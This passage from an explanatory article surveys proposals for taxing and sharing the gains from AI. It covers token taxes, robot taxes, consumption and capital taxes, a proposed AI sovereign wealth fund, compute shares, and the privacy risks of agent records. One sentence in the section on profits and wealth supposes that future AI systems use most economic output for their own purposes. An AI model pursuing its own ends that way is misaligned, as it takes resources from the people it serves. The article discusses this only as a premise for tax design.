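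A fixed tax per token would also distort the choice between models. At $5 per million tokens, it would add 10% to GPT-6 Astra's top price of $50 but 125% to Kimi K2.6's price of $4. Irwin and colleagues prefer a percentage of the bill, partly because the number of tokens in the same sentence varies by model and language. They want cloud companies to audit the token counts, but they acknowledge that taxing operators who run models on their own chips is an unsolved problem, since nobody bills them for tokens.

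### When a robot tax makes sense

Bill Gates has called for taxes on robots and AI tokens to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) finds a different reason for a robot tax. In its model, robots widen the pay gap between routine workers, whose jobs they do, and other workers, whom they make more productive. Automation also raises total tax revenue in the model, so there is no lost revenue to replace.

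The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it is too generous to people on low incomes, highly paid workers can cut their hours and claim the same benefits. A robot tax narrows the pay gap, which makes this less tempting and lets the government help routine workers more. But the tax also leads firms to use too few robots.

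In a version of the model fitted to the US economy, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade and 0.6% in the third. The tax then falls to zero, because the older workers who could not change occupation have retired. Young people can still choose non-routine work, and a permanent tax would weaken their reason to do so.

That last step requires an occupation that robots complement. If machines could do nearly all skilled work, young people would have no safe occupation to train for, so the model is of little use for that case. It fits the present better, when automation affects some workers much more than others.

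### Taxing profits, spending and wealth

Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that governments should mostly tax what people buy, as long as people remain the main consumers. A consumption tax at a constant rate works like a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. It would therefore still raise money from the owners of machines after most wages had disappeared, though only when those owners spent their money. If the government used the proceeds to pay everyone the same amount, people who spent little would gain overall.

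Korinek and Lockwood would accept token taxes on chatbots and similar services that consumers buy, but would exempt business use because taxing business inputs makes firms produce less efficiently, as in the freelance example. Irwin and colleagues also favour this exemption. But most machine labour would work for businesses, so a token tax that exempts them would raise revenue without discouraging firms from replacing staff. Casar's bill is meant to discourage replacement, even though it would make firms somewhat less efficient.

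Taxes on profit need not reduce investment if they fall only on rents, which are returns above the minimum investors need to invest. Suppose a $30,000 robot must earn $1,500 a year after wear and upkeep to be worth buying, but earns $10,000 during a shortage. The government could take most of the extra $8,500 and the robot would still be worth buying. In practice, rents are hard to tell from a reward for risk, because investors back many AI companies expecting most to fail. Companies can also shift profits to countries with lower taxes.

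A one-off tax on existing wealth can't discourage investment that has already happened. But investors who had seen one such tax would expect another, and would invest less or move their money. An annual wealth tax avoids the surprise but discourages saving every year.

In a more distant future, AI systems might use most of the economy's output for their own purposes and leave little for people to buy. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the machines' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. Under another set of plausible assumptions, the best tax rate is 11%, so the theory gives stronger support for taxing this capital than for any particular rate.

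### Giving the public a share

Public ownership of shares in AI companies would give people an income from machine labour without a new tax every year. It would also insure them against losing their jobs to AI, because the shares would pay little if AI disappointed and a lot if it replaced most workers. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public funds that hold these shares, "Universal Basic Capital", which would give the shares to individuals, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits.

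The most ambitious bill is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics. Each would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company, halving every existing owner's stake.

The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. At that rate, it would need nearly $7 trillion to give each of about 342 million Americans $1,000, the amount Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares, and unprofitable companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have little cash at first.

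A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose company directors. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. These limits matter because whoever controlled the commission would have half the votes in most large American AI companies. Giving the shares to individuals would spread that power, though many people would probably sell them early.

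Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which they could use or sell. In January 2026 the world had computing power equivalent to 15 million H100 chips. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would have given each person about 13 minutes per working day of a GPT-5-level digital worker's time. Each share would grow as companies built more chips, but the price of computing power could fall at the same time, so a share would not guarantee anyone a living.

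### Flight, entrenchment and surveillance

Controls and taxes in one country can push the work into another. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports the Tax Foundation's warning that ending tax breaks for American data centres could drive their construction overseas. A token tax collected where customers use the AI would avoid this, since moving the servers wouldn't change the tax owed. But an insurer could avoid that tax by having AI agents process its claims at a foreign subsidiary and importing only the decisions, so the tax would also have to cover services that machines produce abroad.

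Rules also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. If registration, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 50% for one with $10 million. Exempting small companies would help, but it would give companies a reason to stay below the threshold or split up. Public ownership could also entrench large companies, because a government that owned half of them would lose money whenever a new competitor took their customers.

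Agent identifiers and token audits would create records of what people ask machines to do. These records might reveal a customer's illness, a journalist's source or the plans of an opposition party. *Law at the Speed of AI* also covers proposals to monitor agents in real time, which would collect far more information than an identifier does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) does not settle when an identifier should reveal who the user is, and warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular people's agents.

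One safeguard is to split the records between two bodies, so that the one that holds people's identities can't see what their agents do, and investigators need a court order to combine the records. This would protect people from companies and dishonest officials, but not from a government that controlled both bodies and the courts.
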